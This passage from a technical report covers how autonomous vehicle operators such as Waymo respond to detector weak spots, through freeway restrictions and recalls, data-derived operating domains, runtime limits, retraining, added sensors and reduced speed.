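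| 18 May | Seven vehicles in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction |
| 19 May | Waymo restricted freeway driving again |
| 8 June | Waymo's Safety Board decided on a recall |
| 16 June | Waymo began to install new software |
| 25 June | Freeway driving began to resume |
| 29 June | All vehicles capable of driverless operation had the new software |

Waymo said the events in May happened because the system either failed to recognise the construction zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. A better detector could have helped only with the first problem. The new software addressed both and made vehicles slow down when they might be in a construction zone. Waymo separately improved its handling of planned zones and allowed more remote assistance.

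Waymo had to exclude much more than the fault itself, because a vehicle that fails to recognise construction zones cannot follow a rule to avoid them. It restricted freeway driving instead, which it could enforce with a map. NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026) again lists the restriction as an interim measure. The restriction took effect quickly, but the repair took more than five weeks, measured from the second restriction to the return to freeways.

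The problem came back in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) adds that Waymo had updated its software on 6 November to reduce exposure to closed lanes. The three vehicles entered coned-off lanes three days after that update.

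California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) then barred Waymo from the state's freeways, and Waymo stopped using freeways nationwide. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo filed the recall on 19 November and was still developing a remedy. No collisions or injuries had resulted. The recall covered 4,488 vehicles, according to Rivers.

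These events give a rough idea of how much evidence an operator needs before it lifts an exclusion. Waymo had eight incidents in 37 days, or about one every four and a half days. If incidents occurred independently and the amount of freeway driving stayed the same, Waymo would have needed about 14 days without an incident to show, at the usual 95% level, that an update had lowered the rate at all. The incidents were not independent, since several vehicles sometimes failed on the same day, probably at the same roadworks, so Waymo would have needed longer.

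An exclusion also makes it harder to gather the evidence needed to lift it. Vehicles that stay off the freeway record no driverless journeys there, so the manufacturer has to test with a safety driver, in simulation or on a closed track. In some places, the manufacturer also needs permission to expand the ODD. According to Waymo, in November 2025 the California DMV approved an expanded ODD that added areas such as San Diego and Sacramento and allowed a new vehicle.

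Waymo could exclude conditions more easily because it owned its fleet. It could restrict every vehicle at once without asking anyone to visit a workshop. A carmaker that sells automated driving to private customers would be taking away a function they had paid for, so it would probably hesitate longer when the evidence for a slice was uncertain.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes Waymo vehicles that stopped for a school bus but set off again while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. No suitable exclusion exists for school buses, because a taxi can meet one on almost any street, just as it can meet a person in dark clothing. Waymo updated the software instead. Claims Journal reports that in November 2026 NHTSA began to examine whether the update had failed, because most of the violations under review had happened after it.

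### Deriving the domain from recorded data

Waymo added exclusions to a domain that people had defined. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, instead calculate the whole domain from recordings. Each recorded condition is a point whose coordinates are measured quantities. For a car, these might be rainfall, brightness and speed. A kernel, a bell-shaped function, surrounds each point xᵢ and gives its affinity to any other condition x:

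αᵢ(x) = exp(−½ Σₖ (xₖ − xᵢₖ)² / vᵢₖ)

The affinity is 1 at the point itself and falls towards 0 with distance. The value vᵢₖ sets how far the kernel reaches along quantity k. Points with close neighbours get wide kernels, which close the gaps between them, and isolated points get narrow ones. The method then combines all N kernels:

α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) (1 − α₂(x)) … (1 − α_N(x))

If a new condition has affinities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2 to three recorded points and almost none to the rest, the total is 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.76. The condition belongs to the domain if this total reaches a threshold. Engineers set the threshold by holding out some recorded conditions and choosing what share of such conditions the domain may wrongly exclude, for example 10%.

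Engineers can also supply points that must lie outside. The algorithm finds the excluded point with the highest affinity and shrinks the kernel that contributes most to that affinity. It repeats this until every excluded point's affinity is below a fixed limit.

Christensen and colleagues tested the method on data from an aircraft collision-avoidance system whose true domain they already knew. For the part of the system that advises pilots to climb or descend, they used 622,110 recorded points. At the 10% setting, more than 99% of the validation samples the method accepted were in the domain, but it accepted only 59% of the in-domain samples. For the part that advises turns, it accepted 46% of the in-domain samples. The recordings did not cover large parts of the permitted domain, so the method left those parts out.

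In another test, the researchers removed a region from the data and checked how often the calculated domain wrongly included points from it. A convex hull, the smallest shape without dents or holes that encloses all the points, included 55% of the test points from that region. The kernels included 4.2%, and 0.55% after they added the region's points as exclusions. This gives the kernels a clear advantage for a domain with gaps in the middle, such as one that permits rain by day and dry roads at night but not rain at night.

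However, the method cannot determine which conditions should be outside the domain. Christensen and colleagues stress that the domain reflects where data are dense, not where operation is safe. It therefore includes rainy nights if test vehicles often drove in them, even if the detector missed many pedestrians, and leaves out fog if nobody recorded any, even if the detector works perfectly in it. The algorithm also guarantees low affinity only at the excluded points, so an unsafe region without such points may remain inside.

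Slice discovery could supply the missing points, but its results cannot be used directly. The method does not allow the same condition to be both inside and outside the border, and even on the invented slice the detector finds four people in five. Marking each miss as an excluded point would therefore put misses and hits from the same street and minute on opposite sides of the border. The testers would first have to decide which miss rate is too high, then mark every recording from conditions that exceed it as excluded. They would still need a proxy for pedestrians' clothing, which is not a coordinate of the operating conditions.

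A domain made of hundreds of thousands of kernels is also hard to read. It passes the first test in that it uses measured quantities and a computer can evaluate it exactly, but a passenger or regulator would find "no driving in rain at night" much easier to check. The calculated domain is more useful for showing engineers where a written ODD covers more than the recordings support.

### Restricting the domain during the drive

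Runtime restriction narrows the permitted conditions during a trip to account for the vehicle's current state, which a domain fixed beforehand does not do. For example, if dirt covers part of a camera, the vehicle might be allowed to continue in daylight but not in the dark. Cleaning the camera restores the full domain.

An exclusion can apply to fewer vehicles when the weakness depends on the equipment. If the hypothetical detector performed badly on rainy nights only when the windscreen in front of the camera was smeared, the manufacturer could restrict the vehicles with smeared windscreens and leave the others in service. The testers would have to record the state of the windscreen in their table to find this connection.

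Christensen and colleagues suggest a gradual version based on their affinity, which falls as conditions move away from the recorded ones. As it falls, the vehicle could alert an operator or reduce its functions before it reaches the border, giving it more time to leave the domain safely. However, the affinity measures only how familiar the conditions are, not how safe they are.

Runtime restriction therefore works only for slices that the vehicle can detect while driving. It can detect a dirty lens, a failed sensor or heavy rain, but not a person whom all its sensors have missed.

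### Retraining the detector

When no exclusion fits, the manufacturer has to change the system or the way it drives. Retraining is the usual response to a slice, and it costs no driving time. If retraining brought the invented slice down to the miss rate of everyone else, the numbers would compare as follows:

| Measure | Pedestrians encountered | Misses | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10% |
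| Exclude night and rain | 8,800 | 820 | 9.3% |
| Repair the slice completely | 10,000 | 958 | 9.6% |

The exclusion prevents more misses than retraining, but mainly because the vehicle meets fewer people and avoids other failures on rainy nights. Retraining helps everyone in the slice, including people on wet roads after the rain, but nobody knows beforehand whether it will work.

Zhang and colleagues found a slice of partly hidden bicycles in one set of images and used its written description to find similar bicycles in the training data. Besides the gain in average precision, they report average recall, which is more relevant to missed objects. It rose from 39.3% to 41.1% with ordinary further training on bicycles and to 47.1% with training that emphasised the slice, averaged over three repetitions.

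These results cover all bicycles, not just the partly hidden ones. They show that training on a slice can improve the whole class, but a safety team would still have to measure performance on the slice itself. Even after the improvement, average recall was below 50% on this demanding measure, and part of the improvement may have come from the higher learning rate.

Retraining also depends on finding the right slice. In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues repaired a classifier of celebrity portraits using slices from three discovery methods. Accuracy on the worst group after the repair was 88% with slices from GH-ESD, 83% with slices from Domino and 60% with slices from FACTS. The choice of slices probably accounts for most of the difference, because the repair procedure was the same each time.

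A patent from Cruise, General Motors' self-driving company, describes this use of slices for vehicles (Bien, Zhao and colleagues, 2025, *Automatic slice discovery and slice tuning for data mining in autonomous systems*). Its first claim covers a model that receives data on the vehicle's performance and the surrounding scene. One part of the model starts from road events and another from poor performance. The model identifies attributes and thresholds that define a slice and passes them to a program that searches for matching training data.

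An exclusion also needs attributes with thresholds, but the claim uses them only to build a dataset and mentions no change to the ODD. This is sensible, because engineers can use a slice to collect pictures even if it would fail the tests for an exclusion. For example, they can search old recordings for people in dark clothing, even though a vehicle cannot avoid encountering them. A patent claim shows what a company wanted to protect, but not how well the method worked or whether the company used it.

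### Other sensors and lower speed

A second sensor can help where the first fails for reasons that retraining cannot remove, such as a lack of light. Lidar supplies its own light and a thermal camera registers heat, so darkness should affect both less than it affects an ordinary camera. The benefit depends on whether the sensors miss the same people. If a camera and a second sensor each missed 20% of the people in the invented slice, and their misses were independent, both would miss 4% of them. If the second sensor instead missed half of the people the camera missed, both would miss 10%.

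Independence is doubtful for this slice because the black car in the rain returned almost no lidar points, and dark, wet clothing could be difficult for lidar too. A new sensor also has its own weak slices, such as the motionless people whom lidar detectors tend to miss, so the testers would have to repeat the slice search on the combined system.

Lower speed does not change the miss rate in each image, but it gives the detector more images in which to find someone. Suppose a pedestrian standing in the road first becomes visible at 60 metres and the detector processes ten images per second. With Feifel and colleagues' stopping distance of 45 metres at 50 km/h, the detector has 15 metres in which to find the pedestrian, which is about 1.1 seconds, or 11 images. With 22 metres at 30 km/h, it has 38 metres, which is about 4.6 seconds, or 46 images. The extra images help less than they would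 if misses in successive images were independent. If the car still failed to stop, it would also hit the person at a lower speed.

Like an exclusion, a speed limit needs a recognisable condition, but that condition can be broader. For the invented slice, the operator could slow its vehicles at night whenever the road might be wet, including the hours after rain. This would cover the 16 misses that "night and rain" leaves inside the ODD. Passengers would arrive later instead of losing the service, and the vehicles would keep recording the footage of wet, dark streets that the engineers need for retraining. The operator would still have to show that a miss rate of 20% is acceptable at the lower speed. If it cannot, it should exclude the condition until the detector improves.
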